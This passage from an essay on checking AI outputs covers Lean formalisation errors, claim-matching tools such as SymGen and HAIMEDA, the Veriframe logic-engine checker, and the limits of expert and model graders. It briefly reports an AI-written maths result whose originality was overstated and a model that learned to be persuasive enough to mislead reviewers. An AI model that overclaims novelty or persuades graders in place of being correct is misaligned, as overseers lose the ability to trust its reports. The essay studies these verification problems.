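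Like Rice's theorem, this result applies only to a program that must always answer and always be right. A translator that may decline to answer can avoid mistakes by requiring the author to prove that *n* exists, as a careful human referee would. This result also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which arose because nothing required the two arguments to match.

In spring 2026 Meta announced a library of 45,000 Lean declarations from its attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness to the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book for which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another reported that the algebraic geometry section contained proofs only of results already in Mathlib.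 These are comments on individual books, not a full audit, but they suggest that the AI systems were bad at checking faithfulness.

Formalising a textbook is a harder test than formalising Fermat's Last Theorem because every definition and theorem has to be right, not only the final statement. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean experts, supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage. A mistranslated definition wouldn't make Lean accept a false theorem, but later theorems that used the definition would be about the wrong thing.

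No one seems to have published a direct reply to Bastounis and colleagues, but others have written about the same issue. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. He lists the Navier–Stokes result among formalised theorems. By his definition, the Lean proof counts as a formal proof whether or not it follows the paper. Buzzard is more cautious and considers Lean code important evidence once someone has tested it.

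Translation is harder outside pure mathematics. Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) point out in *FormalScience* that physics has its own notation and techniques, such as the Dirac notation of quantum mechanics, which current models struggle to formalise.

### Matching claims to a source

People can check a factual report by splitting it into claims and checking each one, though few would try to formalise the whole report. Suppose a report states that pump BF-1HTJ0 failed on 3 November 2024 because water reached its circuit board. A program can look up the identifier and the date in the source documents. The cause is harder to check, because the source may describe it in different words or not mention it at all.

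One approach stops the model from writing the facts itself. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (Zewe, 2024) describes SymGen, a system developed at MIT. The user supplies a table, such as the statistics of a basketball game. To include a fact from the table, the model writes the name of the cell, and ordinary software then replaces that name with the cell's contents. Readers can hover over a copied phrase to see where it came from and concentrate on the parts of the text that aren't linked to a cell.

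Copying prevents the model from misquoting a number, but the model can still link to the wrong cell. If it writes that a player scored 12 points and links to the column for rebounds, the number will match the table but the sentence will be false. In a user study, people checked text about 20% faster with SymGen than with standard methods. The 2024 version worked only with tables.

Other systems check the text after the model has written it. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built one called HAIMEDA for a German expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. It works in three steps:

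1. Before the model writes anything, a set of logical rules checks that the expert has supplied enough information. A description of the damage, for example, can rest on the device's type, serial number and category, or on its category, a description of the damage and the party involved.
2. After the model has written a section, the software extracts dates, numbers, identifiers, key phrases and longer statements from both the expert's input and the draft.
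3. It compares the two in both directions, to find claims in the draft that the input doesn't support and information from the input that the draft leaves out.

Dates and identifiers have to match exactly, apart from differences in format. The software accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03, but flags BF-1HTJO, which ends in the letter O instead of a zero. It compares longer statements using five measures of similarity, such as how many words they share and how close their meanings are according to a language model.

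Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times, using real statements, invented ones, and drafts with important information removed.

| Part of the text | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

The rules in the first step caught every missing requirement. But 17% of the invented details got through even where the comparison was exact, because the software can compare only what its patterns recognise. The hardest invented content to catch was slightly altered identifiers within a sentence, stock phrases that suited the type of section but not the case, and added details with no basis in the input. When a draft left something out, the software had no sentence to compare, so it had to infer the omission from the lack of a good match.

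These rates are too low for anyone to rely on the software alone. If a report contains five invented statements and the software has an independent 72% chance of catching each, it will catch all five only 19% of the time. The table also doesn't show how often the software flagged correct statements. A perfect match shows only that a claim agrees with the source, so if the expert typed in the wrong date, the report will repeat it.

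Sigloch and Benzmüller also timed the expert on three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. With HAIMEDA, writing took half as long and searching documents took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Overall, he spent 30% less time. Six reports by one person are too few to establish how much time HAIMEDA saves, but they show how faster writing can leave a person with more to check.

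### Sending claims to a logic engine

A program can test whether a claim follows from other facts. *The Model Proposes, the Engines Dispose* (2026) describes Veriframe, a tool that makes a model support each claim in its answer with evidence from one of four programs. Prolog can search a limited set of possibilities, Z3 can check arithmetic and logical constraints, and Lean can check general proofs. Octave does numerical calculations, which can disprove a general claim by finding a counterexample but can't prove it.

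The model has to translate each claim into a form that one of these programs accepts, and it can get the translation wrong. In one run, it made a true claim about every network with 41 points and 133 connections. Its evidence was a Z3 calculation that put conditions on a single number and didn't describe a network. Z3's answer was correct but irrelevant to the claim, so Veriframe rejected it.

Over 62 runs, the model produced 1,044 pieces of evidence. Veriframe confirmed 644, refuted 130 and rejected 173, about one in six, because they didn't establish the claim they were supposed to support. These figures come from the developer's own account of his tool.

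A second language model helps judge whether the evidence fits the claim, so the system still depends on a fallible checker. Software can also misread that model's verdict. An earlier project that influenced Veriframe searched verdicts for the word "COMPLETE", which also appears in "NOT COMPLETE", and so misread 11 of 27 real verdicts as "COMPLETE". Veriframe now treats an unclear verdict as a failure.

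### Research findings

A finding can be true without being new. Logic engines can't check whether it is new, because that depends on what other people have written. Veriframe's developer used it on four research questions, and each time it produced a correct answer that was already in the literature. One had been in a textbook since 1993. He then tried a public list of 280 supposedly open problems and found that published work had already settled 257 of them.

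Experts can sometimes spot exaggerated claims of originality. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, August 2026) reported that the key step in one AI-written result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that the result was less original than OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper. A formal proof wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would only show that the theorem was true, and the dispute was about credit.

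A research paper usually contains several kinds of claim, and each needs a different check:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The reported average follows from the data | Run the analysis again |
| An earlier paper found the same effect | Read the earlier paper |
| The result is new | Search the literature, which may miss something |
| The effect is real | Repeat the experiment with new data |
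| The effect is important | Ask people who know the field |

A program can do the first check and help with the next two. Repeating an experiment takes as long as the experiment itself, which could be years for Wei's example of an untested diet. Even if an AI proposes a thousand findings a day, the experiments take just as long, so people need a way to decide which findings are worth testing.

Experts or other models could grade outputs other than code. Even in mathematics, this depends heavily on experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, and acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Good reviewers can find subtle mistakes, as they did in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that took several reviewers two months. Reviewers may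 also do worse when a model has learned to be persuasive, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment.

Model graders are much faster, but the evidence so far calls for caution. The AI systems that checked Meta's textbook translations missed serious errors, and the model that judged program specifications for Agarwal and colleagues missed many faulty ones. Both tasks involved translation into a formal language, so these results don't show how well a model would judge a biology experiment.

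A direct test would use findings that other researchers have already tried to reproduce. Experts and models would grade the original papers without knowing the outcomes, and the test would compare their grades with those outcomes. Some of the papers should be AI-written, including some by the models doing the grading. The outcomes would have to be recent enough that the models hadn't seen them in training.

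### Advice

Some advice is close enough to mathematics that a machine can check most of it. The blogger who wrote about Navier–Stokes suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a contract written as software caps someone's liability at a certain amount.

Personal advice usually also involves a prediction and a preference. Suppose someone with a $300,000 interest-only mortgage asks a model whether to choose a fixed rate of 5% or a variable rate that starts at 4%. In the first year, the fixed rate would cost $15,000, and the variable rate, if it didn't change, would cost $12,000. A program can check both figures and confirm the terms against the lender's documents.

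A program can't verify the advice "Choose the variable rate." But the model could instead output a claim that a program can prove, such as that, ignoring fees, the variable rate will cost less over five years if it averages below 5%. The borrower still has to judge how likely rates are to rise, and whether they could afford $24,000 a year if the rate reached 8%.
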